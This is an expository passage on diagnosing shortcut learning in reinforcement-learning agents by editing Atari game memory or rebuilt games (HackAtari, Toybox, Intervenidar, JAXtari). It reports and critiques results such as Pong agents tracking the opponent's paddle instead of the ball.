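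It would be useful to know in advance which changes will cause the most forgetting. Sun and colleagues propose measuring the difference between two tasks by how far apart their best policies or action values are, but finding those usually requires training on both tasks first. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the relation between forgetting and task similarity has not yet been quantified in reinforcement learning. The factorial Atari games would be good for measuring it. An experimenter could train an agent on default Space Invaders, fine-tune separate copies on variants with one, two or three changes, and then test every copy on the default game again.

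## Editing console memory to find what the agent relies on

To find out which feature of a game an agent depends on, an experimenter needs to change that feature alone, preferably without making the game harder. The console's switches rarely allow this, but overwriting its memory during play often does.

### How a memory edit works

An Atari 2600 cartridge holds the game's fixed program, while the console's 128 bytes of RAM hold the values that change during play, such as positions, speeds and remaining lives. The program repeatedly reads and updates these values and uses them to draw the screen. Researchers don't have the games' source code, but the emulator lets them read and overwrite the RAM. Blüml and colleagues describe this as the only practical way to alter the games.

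An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the byte that holds the property. Earlier projects had already mapped many of these bytes, mainly to give agents lists of objects.
2. Check that the byte controls the property. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle appears in bytes 21 and 50. Changing byte 50 does nothing, because the game overwrites it at the next step, while changing byte 21 moves the paddle.
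3. Overwrite the byte at every step and leave the rest of the program running.

*HackAtari* uses Freeway as a simple example. Bytes 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Bytes 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive in columns.

Some edits, such as starting the player in a different place or loading another level, only need to happen once, when the game resets. HackAtari can also replace the reward, for example to give more points for reaching the joey in Kangaroo and fewer for punching monkeys. In a zero-shot test, a new reward changes only the recorded score, because the frozen agent no longer learns from it.

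Memory edits add almost no computing time. HackAtari can also recolour the finished picture pixel by pixel, which works in any game but is slow enough that its developers recommend it for testing but not training.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left. A player scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The reported score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

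The program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle stays close to the ball's height. An agent can therefore return the ball by moving to the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and both strategies earn nearly the same reward during training.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used an object-centric agent with human-readable decision rules to discover that agents learn the second habit. They also trained ordinary pixel agents with PPO for 20 million frames, using three seeds, and tested agents in two altered versions of Pong. In the first, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the second, called LazyEnemy, it is visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

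With the opponent hidden, the pixel agent failed even to catch the ball. This is strong evidence that the agent relies on seeing the opponent, since a player doesn't need to see the opponent to return a ball. But the network might instead have failed because a screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in training. LazyEnemy avoids this problem by keeping every object on the screen.

To make LazyEnemy, the experimenter finds the byte that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving towards the agent. Let $v_t$ be this speed at step $t$ and $y_t$ the opponent's height. At each step, the edit sets

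$$y_t \leftarrow \begin{cases} y_{t-1} & \text{if } v_t > 0 \\ y_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The opponent freezes while the ball approaches the agent and moves normally once the agent hits it back. The ball moves and bounces as before.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 80, and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 140. In the default game, the opponent follows the ball and is also near 140 by then, so an agent that copies the opponent's height returns the ball. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is still at 80, so the same agent is 60 pixels away from the ball and misses it.

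If anything, the game is easier for a player who watches the ball, because the opponent now has only the time of the ball's return flight to reach it.

The follow-up experiments in *HackAtari* measured this failure. PPO agents trained for 10 million frames in the default game averaged 16.0 there, or about a 21 to 5 win, and −12.6 in LazyEnemy, or about a 21 to 8 loss. Agents trained in LazyEnemy itself averaged 18.1, which shows that the network can follow the ball from pixels. Agents trained in the default game could use the opponent's position to decide where to move, and they didn't learn to play well without that cue.

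The default-trained agents still did better than a random player, which averaged −20.1. They may have partly used the ball's position, or been lucky when the ball arrived near the height of the frozen paddle. The average score can't distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would be to place the opponent at a chosen height while the ball approaches and measure where the agent moves. If the agent's paddle went up and down with the opponent's, it would be hard to explain except as copying.

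### Why maps of the network's attention missed it

A common way to check what an agent relies on is to draw an importance map, also called a saliency map, which is a heatmap over the screen showing which pixels most affected the network's choice of action. Some methods calculate how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others blur or alter parts of the screen and record how the output changes.

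For the Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they might for a competent player. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the maps don't help explain why the agent fails when the opponent disappears. They show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not how the network uses it. A good player might look at the opponent to decide where to aim, whereas these agents used the height of the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball's height.

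In the default game, the opponent's height nearly always matches the ball's, so ordinary play can't show which one the agent follows. To find out, the experimenter has to make the two heights vary independently.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) lists other problems with these maps. The results depend on an object's size, colour and edges, and different methods can produce different maps of the same decision. People also tend to invent a plausible strategy to fit what they see. The paper cites a finding by Atrey and colleagues that researchers had experimentally tested only 7% of the claims they based on such maps.

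### From 50 variants to more than 224

When HackAtari came out in 2024, it had 50 variants of 16 games. By the time of the larger study in 2025, Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 variants of over 33 games. Many of them are simplifications:

- In Freeway, all the cars stop.
- In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, the blocks line up and stay still.
- In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear.
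- In Seaquest, a submarine game, the enemies disappear.
- In Space Invaders, the three shields stand 1 or 3 pixels to the right of their usual position.

The shield variants are an unusually small change, and Blüml and colleagues say that people often don't notice it. Some of the largest edits add gravity to Boxing or make the ball drift sideways in Breakout.

If an agent scores lower in a simplified game, added difficulty can't be the reason. But results from the 2024 paper show that an edit can make a game easier to survive without making it easier to score. All the agents below trained with PPO for 10 million frames.

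| Edit | Default-trained, default game | Default-trained, edited game | Trained in edited game | Random player, edited game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway, cars in columns | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 |
| Frostbite, ice still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 59 |
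| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 |

In most of these games, agents trained in the edited version did about as well as, or better than, agents do in the default game. In those games, default-trained agents scored low in the edited version because of what they had learned, not because that version was harder.

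In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained in the edited game scored nothing. Kangaroo agents can normally earn points by punching monkeys, but the edit removes the monkeys. The remaining points come from fruit and from reaching the joey at the top of the screen, which a new agent is unlikely to do by accident. A default-trained agent that scores zero in the edited game has certainly not learned to rescue the joey. But it had learned to earn points in a way that the edit removed, so its score doesn't show that it relied on a misleading cue the way the Pong agents did.

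### Six kinds of pixel agent on 32 variants

In their 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues covered many more agents and games. They tested DQN, PPO, IMPALA and three variants of DQN. C51 predicts the distribution of future rewards, i-DQN trains a chain of value estimates, each serving as the target for the next, and M-DQN adds a term that keeps the policy from becoming too certain.

Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on the default game. Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the others from public collections, where C51 was available for only 12 of the 17 games. Without further training, every agent then played 30 episodes of each version, 10 with each of three random seeds. The paper is inconsistent about whether these seeds refer to three separately trained agents or only to three sets of test games. If they refer only to test games, the results are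 weaker evidence about each method in general.

The paper also gives the number of variants as 30 in one place and 32 in another. The right figure is 32, because the full list has 32 entries across the 17 games and the results include scores for all of them. Blüml and colleagues list the paper as a preprint that they presented at two workshops in 2025, so such slips aren't very surprising.

The next table shows selected results as interquartile mean scores, with the default score before the arrow and the variant score after it.

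| Edit | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 96 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 259 → 8 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice still | 5,431 → 198 | 5,165 → 22 | 6,198 → 0 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
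| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | – | 3,667 → 328 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 19 → −18 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 14,030 → 757 | – | 11,251 → 1,573 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 123,623 → 0 | 6,336 → 1,134 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | – | 3,225 → 3,853 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
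| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | – | 3,225 → 1,037 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 31,894 → 24,688 | 55,411 → 9,726 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

M-DQN mostly performed like the other DQN-based agents. Its score fell from 20 to −16 in Pong and from 34 to about 0 in Freeway when the cars were stopped.

In Freeway, the chicken can only move up and down, and IMPALA's 35 crossings show that the stopped cars don't block its way, so an agent that always moved up would presumably do very well. The other agents evidently didn't do this, and may have been waiting for the cars to pass.

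Another Freeway edit, "stop all cars edge", stops the cars at the edge of the screen and leaves the road clear, judging by its name. With this edit, PPO made 39 crossings, C51 made 34 and M-DQN made 40, all more than in the default game. This suggests that these three agents could cross without moving traffic, but not with cars stopped in view on the road. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, making only 11 crossings with the cars at the edge. Testing only one of these two edits would have been misleading about any of the four agents.

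One of the two shield shifts is 3 pixels, or about 1.6 pixels in the shrunken picture that the network receives. Even this small shift lowered DQN's score by 89% and M-DQN's by 87%. PPO and IMPALA lost much less, and their uncertainty intervals overlap with those for the default game. Exact shield positions seem to matter much more to some agents than to others, although the experiment doesn't show what the agents used them for.

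Colour changes caused some of the largest drops. Repainting the agent's own boxer took every agent from a near-certain win to roughly the level of a random player. In River Raid, a colour change left all five agents tested with fewer points than a random player gets. A person would barely be affected by these changes. This kind of failure differs from the one in Pong, because an agent that has only seen its boxer in one colour may recognise it by that colour, and so lose track of its own position, which it needs to play.

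Not every edit lowered the agents' scores. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, while PPO's dropped from 29,288 to 4,244. The agents can sometimes take advantage of an easier game, so the paper's description of the failures as systematic is a little too strong.

### Is IMPALA the exception?

In the table, IMPALA hardly suffered from the frozen opponent in Pong, and it was the only agent to cross the road well among the stopped cars. Its average across the variants was above the expert reference because it did very well in some of them. But it beat the expert in only five of the 15 variants used for the individual comparison (Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Space Invaders and Star Gunner), and in others, such as Kangaroo and Frostbite, it scored nothing.

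The earlier figure for its large losses, 10 of 15 games, may overstate how common they are, since Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 variants partly because most agents did badly in them. In their published scores for all 32 variants, IMPALA loses more than half its performance in 16 and PPO in 20. By this count, IMPALA is more robust than PPO, but by less than the Pong and Freeway results suggest.

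It is unclear why IMPALA does better. Blüml and colleagues suggest its V-trace correction, its many parallel actors and its smoother policy updates. IMPALA also has a more elaborate network than the original DQN design, which could matter just as much. The paper doesn't settle this, because it describes PPO's network as DQN-style in the main text and IMPALA-style in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference, since PPO failed in Pong with a similar one. Training IMPALA and PPO with each of the two networks, and testing all four combinations in LazyEnemy, would show whether the network explains the difference.

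### Changing colours in Breakout during training

Beylier and colleagues tracked the effect of a colour change throughout training, whereas the tests above used agents that had already finished training. They trained ten agents on Breakout with each of four methods: DQN, PPO, A2C (a close relative of A3C whose copies update at the same time) and QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of rewards as C51 does. After every million training steps, each agent played ten episodes of the normal game and ten of an altered version.

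One alteration changed the colour of the bricks. The other served as a control. It changed a similar number of pixels, in the score display and the wall above the bricks, but nothing the player needs. Beylier and colleagues measured the effect as the change in average score divided by the normal score, so 0 means no loss and −1 means the agent scored nothing.

With recoloured bricks, DQN and QR-DQN approached −1 during training, while A2C and PPO stayed close to 0. The control had no measurable effect on any of the four. So DQN and QR-DQN were sensitive to the change in the bricks specifically, rather than to any change in the picture.

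This was not visible in the normal scores, where QR-DQN looked as good as A2C and PPO. All three reached about 400 points, while DQN levelled off at about 200.

Beylier and colleagues also measured how much each object contributed to the network's decisions. They calculated importance maps for a fixed set of 50 screens and added up the importance of each object's pixels. Early in training, importance shifted away from the bricks and score and towards the ball and paddle for all four methods. For DQN and QR-DQN, it later shifted back until the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. This seems to be partly because DQN and QR-DQN learn from stored experience.

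In Breakout, importance maps correctly pointed to the weakness, although they had missed the one in Pong. The Breakout weakness was easier to find with a map because recolouring the bricks tests whether the agent depends on them at all, which is roughly what a map measures. In Pong, the map correctly showed that the opponent mattered but not how the agent used it, which was the important question. Beylier and colleagues also took more care than is usual. They averaged over many screens and agents, got the same pattern with three other kinds of map, and confirmed it by changing the game.

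Their result fits the earlier finding that, when Breakout's bricks were invisible, Rainbow-IQN did much worse than the DQN agents, which had trained for less time, although the agents also differed in other ways.

It fits less well with the results of Blüml and colleagues, whose DQN scored 123 in the normal game and 144 with all the bricks red. The choice of colour may explain this. The network receives a greyscale image, so a new colour matters only if it is lighter or darker than the old one, and some of Breakout's bricks are already red. Colour tests would be easier to compare if experimenters reported how much the brightness changed in that image.

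### What memory edits cannot change

An edit can only change what the game keeps in RAM. The cartridge's program determines how the ball bounces, how the opponent moves and what most objects look like. In LazyEnemy, the program still calculates where the opponent should go, and the edit then puts the paddle back.

This also limits layout changes. HackAtari can change the maze in Ms. Pac-Man because the cartridge contains several and a memory edit can select another. But memory edits can't block a single corridor, or create a series of mazes that differ increasingly from the original, unless the game keeps the walls in memory.

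Some edits also change more than one thing, unlike the one in Pong. In Asterix, changing the character to Obelix raises a random player's score from 219 to 2,063, so the edit evidently makes points much easier to get as well as changing what the agent sees. The Bank Heist variant replaces two of the banks with police cars and also changes the reward for a robbery. The Freeway edit that stops the cars also moves some of them. It is worth watching the edited game and running a random player in it before attributing a drop in score to one feature.

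Two edits with similar names may also differ. When Frostbite's ice blocks were made motionless, a random player scored 59 in the 2024 experiments but 7.5 in the 2025 ones, which suggests that the variant had changed. The scores of PPO agents trained on the default game fell from 313 to 265 in the 2024 experiments and from 301 to 9 in the 2025 ones. Anyone who repeats one of these tests should record the HackAtari version and the exact bytes it overwrites.

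Blüml and colleagues mention two further limitations. The size of a change can't be measured on a common scale, so it is hard to say whether a 50% drop in one variant is worse than a 50% drop in another. If HackAtari becomes a standard benchmark, researchers may also tune their agents to its variants, which would make good scores less meaningful.

Some questions require more control than editing an Atari game's memory allows. Beylier and colleagues wanted to know how the reward shapes what an agent attends to. They needed versions of Pong with a second ball and different rewards for hitting it, so they wrote their own.

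## Rebuilding the game to change one thing at a time

Beylier and colleagues had to write their own Pong because the original cartridge has no code for moving a second ball. Writing a game takes a lot of work, but the experimenter then directly controls every object and rule. They can stop play at any moment, save the position, change one thing, and run the agent from there as often as necessary.

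Rebuilding a game is especially useful for testing explanations of an agent's behaviour. In ordinary play, the agent's choices determine which positions come up, and two explanations may predict the same moves in all of them. Researchers can start a rebuilt game from a position where the explanations predict different moves.

### Toybox

Toybox contains new versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and the maze game Amidar. A 2018 workshop paper, *Toybox*, tested agents on the new Breakout, and a 2019 paper, also called *Toybox*, added experiments on the other two games.

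The program stores two sets of values. One normally stays fixed for a whole game, such as the type of enemies in Amidar, and the other changes from frame to frame, such as a ball's position. The experimenter can export either set as text, edit it in Python and load it back. For example, the developers replaced Amidar's enemies with five that chase the player on sight. Each of their 2019 experiments took fewer than 200 lines of code.

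Toybox is also faster than the ALE. On a laptop, its Breakout ran at 230,000 frames per second, compared with 52,000 for the emulated game. Through Gym, the library that most researchers used, the speeds fell to 7,200 and 3,400.

The developers wanted to test agents the way engineers test software, using acceptance tests that a program passes only if it meets a stated requirement. Testing in supervised learning instead measures average performance on examples held back from training. An agent with a high average score might still fail a requirement that a person would take for granted, such as hitting the last brick in Breakout. Such a failure matters when someone claims that the agent has learned a concept or a strategy, though the developers accept that it doesn't matter if the agent will only ever play the game it trained on.

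### Last bricks, launch angles and shields

For the 2018 tests, the developers trained one PPO agent for 10 million steps and another for 50 million in Toybox's Breakout. The first averaged 407 points out of a possible 864, and the second averaged 777. In each test, an agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play, and the developers ran 30 trials per condition.

In the first test, they left a single brick standing and measured how long the agent took to hit it, repeating this for every brick. The median time ranged from about 20 steps to 400, depending on the brick, with no obvious pattern. The longer-trained agent hit more of the bricks quickly, but its slowest times were no better. One possible reason is that some bricks were rarely the last one left in training. Another is that the agents had learned to keep the ball in play without aiming it.

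The second test changed the angle at which the ball starts moving, in steps of 5 degrees. Scoring was impossible when the ball started horizontally, because it bounced from side to side forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle. Both agents did well from the other angles, though their scores varied a lot. The longer-trained agent cleared the whole wall at least once from each of these angles. It struggled most with vertical launches, when it sometimes kept the ball bouncing straight up and down without making progress.

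The launch-angle result contrasts with the failures in earlier tests. Few of the 72 angles occur at the start of a training game, and the agents may never have seen some of them. The agents could still return the ball, so they had learned more than a fixed response to familiar launches.

The 2019 *Toybox* paper describes a test of whether a Space Invaders agent uses the shields for protection. The developers removed two of the three shields to see whether the agent would spend more time near the remaining one, and ran games with all the shields and with none as controls. The agent's preferred positions didn't appear to change in any condition, so there was no sign that it was seeking shelter. The test had to record the agent's position because the score doesn't show where the agent was.

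However, this version of Space Invaders is a weak test of skill. It contains only the first level, and the developers found that an agent taking random actions could do fairly well in it.

### Testing whether an agent aims at tunnels

In Breakout, a player who clears a column of bricks can send the ball through the gap, where it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and quickly removes many bricks. DQN's developers suggested in 2015 that a strong agent learns to dig such tunnels, and other researchers later pointed to importance maps that highlighted the gap.

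Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, propose a way to turn explanations like this into claims that an experiment could refute. A claim should name the objects that matter, what the agent has learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. Here, the claim is that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel among the bricks and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

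An interventional test of this claim has five steps:

1. **State the claim.** The agent aims at partly finished tunnels in general, not just at one favourite spot.
2. **Derive a prediction.** If a nearly finished tunnel appears in a different column, the agent should send more balls to that column.
3. **Make the edit.** Remove all but one brick from the column, leaving the ball, the paddle and the other columns unchanged.
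4. **Keep a control.** Run the same agent from the same position with the column intact.
5. **Compare many runs.** Repeat both conditions for every column, with many trials and preferably several trained agents.

Let $p_c$ be the share of shots that hit column $c$ when the wall is intact, and $q_c$ the share when that column contains a nearly finished tunnel. The effect of the tunnel is

$$\Delta_c = q_c-p_c$$

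An agent that aims at tunnels should have a positive $\Delta_c$ in every column it can reach. An agent that sends 40% of its shots to the centre, whatever the wall looks like, will finish a central tunnel quickly, but its $\Delta_c$ there will be zero.

*Toybox* (2018) reports a similar test, which removed the rest of each brick's column and timed how long the agent took to hit that brick. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the one trained for 50 million steps tended to send it to the centre column. In the 2019 results, a PPO agent also cleared one central column very quickly. It was a little slower to clear the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left, and it cleared the rest at about the same slower rate.

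The developers rejected the claim that the agents could exploit a tunnel anywhere on the board. They compared columns with each other, without the intact-wall control in step 4, but it is hard to see why an agent with a general ability to aim at tunnels would be fast in only one part of the wall. The agents may still have learned to dig one particular tunnel, and someone watching ordinary games could easily mistake this for a more general strategy.

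Atrey and colleagues tested the importance maps separately, using an A2C agent they had trained for 40 million steps. They slid the bricks sideways and, in another test, moved the ball and paddle too. They also tried mirror images of the board. If the map highlighted the tunnel because the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and the mirrored boards didn't produce mirrored maps.

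This experiment measured the highlighting, not where the ball went, so it undermines the usual evidence for tunnel-aiming but does not directly test the behaviour. The Toybox timings test it directly for PPO, but not for the A2C agent.

### Choosing an edit that tests the claim

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of edit, which differ in what they change:

| Edit | Changes the picture | Changes the game's state | Changes the concept under test |
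|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Blurring part of the screen is a distortion. It can create an image that would never appear in the game, so the network's response may reveal little about normal play. Mirroring the Breakout board is semantics-preserving because the tunnel keeps its role in the game. A fat-hand edit accidentally changes something else that matters to the claim. For example, moving the player can also change which enemies are a threat.

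Even in a rebuilt game, an edit can change more than the intended variable (a "fat-hand" edit). For example, sliding the wall in Breakout also changes the distance between the tunnel and the paddle, so it is worth running a second version that moves the paddle and ball too.

### Enemies and score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of paths and earns points the first time it covers each segment. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one costs a life. A successful agent seems to avoid enemies, but it could have memorised where they will be.

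The Toybox developers watched the original game, concluded that its enemies follow fixed loops, and reproduced these loops with a lookup table that lists each enemy's position over time. Moving an enemy next to the player is therefore useless as a test, because the table puts the enemy back on its old route at the next step. To change the enemies' positions for longer, the experimenter must first give them a new movement rule.

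The 2019 *Toybox* paper compared the lookup table with three such rules. Enemies could sweep the board in a regular pattern, turn at random at each junction, or chase the player on sight. An A2C agent trained with the lookup table still scored at the start under all three, because the enemies begin far away, but it found fewer chances to score as they closed in.

The developers then started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well, but the developers noticed that it was using its limited jumps to pass the enemies. When they disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under all three new rules, but not with the lookup table.

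This suggests that the agent had learned the enemies' routes rather than a general way to avoid them. The results with chasing enemies are weaker evidence, since such enemies would make the game harder for any player. Random movement is a fairer test, but we would still need to train an agent with randomly moving enemies to see how well one can do against them.

Atrey and colleagues found that an A2C agent also depended on Amidar's displayed score. People can play without looking at it, but the game is deterministic, so an agent that follows a familiar route will see the same numbers at the same places. It could use them to track its progress and decide where to go next.

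They changed only the displayed score, in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They kept it fixed for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The comparison covered rewards over the first 1,000 steps of 50 runs per condition. All four edits changed how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early. The random numbers and repeated resets clearly hurt its performance. Yet the importance maps for the score looked much the same as in the normal game, so they did not help predict which edits would do harm.

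The agent evidently responded to a part of the screen that should have been irrelevant. It is less clear that it used the score as a clock, because unfamiliar digits might disturb the network for other reasons. Changing a similar number of pixels in another irrelevant part of the screen, as Beylier and colleagues did in Breakout, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can sometimes reject an explanation by checking recorded play, which is easier than editing the game. The importance maps also seemed to highlight enemies that came close to the player. But when Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, they found little or no relationship between distance and highlighting. Moving the enemies closer or farther away then confirmed that distance had almost no effect.

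### Familiar, reachable and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used another rebuilt Amidar, called Intervenidar, to study how an agent plays from different positions. They divided the game's possible states into three groups:

- **On-policy states** are ones the trained agent normally visits.
- **Off-policy states** are ones that some player could reach but this agent normally doesn't.
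- **Unreachable states** are valid positions that no player could reach from the game's usual start.

For example, a player can only fill segments by walking along them, so normal play can't produce a board with one filled segment far from everywhere the player has been. Such a board still makes sense under the rules, and a person would have no trouble playing from there.

Unreachable states are useful because the agent cannot have seen them in training, whereas it may have visited an off-policy state while exploring. The experimenter often has no record of the training games to check.

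Witty and colleagues measured both how well the agent played and how well it predicted its own reward. Let $\hat v(s)$ be the network's estimate of the reward it will earn from state $s$, $v_\pi(s)$ the reward its policy actually earns on average, and $v^*(s)$ the reward of the best possible policy. In simplified form, the agent generalises well to a group of states if, for every state in it,

$$|\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s)|<\delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s)-v_\pi(s)<\beta$$

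where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small tolerances. The first condition requires accurate predictions and the second requires good play. An agent could satisfy the first by correctly predicting that it is about to lose. Nobody knows the best possible reward in most states, so in practice they compared the rewards of different agents.

The main agent was a DQN with three of the improvements used in Rainbow. It trained until its reward levelled off after about 50 million actions. Witty and colleagues took off-policy states from games played by four people and by differently trained agents, and produced others by having the agent make 10 or 20 random moves. They created unreachable states by editing the board before play began.

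| States | Agent's predictions | Agent's play |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Small errors in both directions | The normal score, used as the control |
| Off-policy | Too high | Generally lasted longer than from unreachable states |
| Unreachable | Too high, with larger errors | Games ended sooner; in one example, the reward fell about tenfold |

In that example, the only change was one filled segment, which put the board slightly closer to completion than usual, yet the agent earned about a tenth of its normal reward. The agent did worst when the board had extra filled segments or the player started in a random place. In these games, it mostly stood still and often died without completing any segments.

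For comparison, Witty and colleagues also trained agents on each kind of edit. The table gives those agents' average rewards as a share of the baseline agent's.

| Edit | Reward of agents trained with the edit |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical path segment | 94% |
| Start the player in a random place | 90% |
| Fill one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its route | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

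The random starts and filled segments are good evidence of narrow learning, because agents trained with them did fairly well. The 14% result for removing enemies is odd, because fewer enemies should make the game safer. It probably reflects a failure in training, so it is a poor baseline for judging the default-trained agent.

Witty and colleagues also compared activity in the network's last layer during the tests and during training. The states where the agent did worst tended to be the farthest from anything in training, which suggests that the network didn't treat a board with one extra filled segment as a small variation on a familiar one.

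### Training on more varied positions

The most effective remedy that Witty and colleagues tried was to begin each training game with random actions. An agent trained with 50 random actions at the start of each game beat the baseline agent in every condition, and scored almost twice as much from human starting positions and unreachable states. When one enemy was shifted along its route, this agent scored close to an agent trained on that change.

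Other adjustments helped less. Halving the fully connected layers worked best among the reductions in network size. Stopping training earlier slightly improved performance in altered states but lowered the normal score, which resembles the rise and fall of DQN's scores in Freeway.

*Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation for why random moves from the usual start help in states those moves can never reach. Suppose the background colour happens to match the best action in the states an agent visits most. The agent may then learn to choose its actions by colour. Training in other reachable states, where the same action is right against different backgrounds, discourages this and makes the agent more likely to cope with a colour it has never seen. Similarly, random starts in Amidar break some of the links between the player's position, the enemies and the filled segments.

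Better generalisation didn't always make later learning easier. Witty and colleagues froze the agents' visual layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps with a different rule for the enemies' movement. The agents that had started with random actions showed no consistent advantage in this retraining.

### JAXtari

JAXtari, from Delfosse and colleagues, applies the same approach to many more games. The paper lists 45, of which 23 have ready-made modifications. Amidar doesn't have any yet.

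The games use JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, and run directly on a graphics processor. Thousands of copies can run at once without exchanging data with a separate emulator. Training PPO from pixels for 100 million steps took an average of 32 minutes on one Nvidia A100, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

An experimenter can edit a game in two ways. An internal modification changes the game's rules, constants or images before JAX compiles it into fast code. A post-step modification lets each step run normally and then changes the result. In Kangaroo, for example, the experimenter can remove the monkeys by replacing the function that controls them, or let that function run and switch the monkeys off after every step. The first method is faster, but the second is convenient for moving or hiding an object without rewriting the rules.

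Both can go beyond what HackAtari's memory edits allow. JAXtari can move Kangaroo's ladders, for instance, although their positions aren't in the original console's memory. Ready-made edits take one line. This starts Pong with the LazyEnemy edit:

`jaxtari.make("pong", mods=["lazy_enemy"])`

### Checking the new games against the originals

Delfosse and colleagues don't claim that their games match the originals frame by frame. They aim for games with the same mechanics that are about as difficult to learn, and they check each one in four stages:

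1. A language model reads the manuals and the ALE documentation and writes a specification of the controls, rules and rewards.
2. Another language model compares the code with this specification, looking for missing rules and for behaviour that the specification doesn't mention.
3. People review the results and play the two versions side by side.
4. PPO trains on both versions, and the experimenters compare its learning curves.

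The second stage can find details that the manual omits. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping on blocks of ice. Pressing the button reverses the ice's direction but removes a block from the igloo. The model flagged code that waives this penalty once the igloo is complete. People then played the original game and confirmed that it does the same.

Toybox's developers relied mainly on a check like the fourth stage. They trained ten agents with each of three methods in both the original games and Toybox's versions, and found similar scores and roughly the same ranking of agents. Space Invaders was an exception because only the original continues to later levels.

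Similar learning curves are useful evidence that two games are equivalent, but not proof. For the 15 JAXtari games they tested most thoroughly, Delfosse and colleagues report final scores of the same order of magnitude as in the ALE, but scores that close could still differ widely. Two agents can also reach the same score in different ways. Agents did find the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist, which is more reassuring.

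### How PPO did in the modified games

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on the normal versions of these 15 games, for 10 million steps with each of three random seeds. Each agent then played ten games of every modified version without further training. Performance fell for most combinations of game and modification and improved only occasionally. In several games, simplifications or new images that left the gameplay unchanged caused agents that play from pixels to fail.

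These results extend the earlier failures to more kinds of change, but the overall average is hard to interpret because some modifications would lower the score of even an agent that had learned no shortcuts. One modification penalises shooting and killing in Seaquest, and a frozen agent cannot learn about the new penalty. Others give the player a single life in Beam Rider and shrink the paddle in Breakout. A drop in these versions is much weaker evidence of narrow learning than a drop when Freeway's chicken turns into a frog.

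Delfosse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reporting visual changes, rule changes, reward changes, simplifications and harder versions separately. They also describe the losses as consistent collapses, partly because the absolute change in performance is well above zero. However, an absolute change can be a gain or a loss, so only the signed change can show that performance fell.

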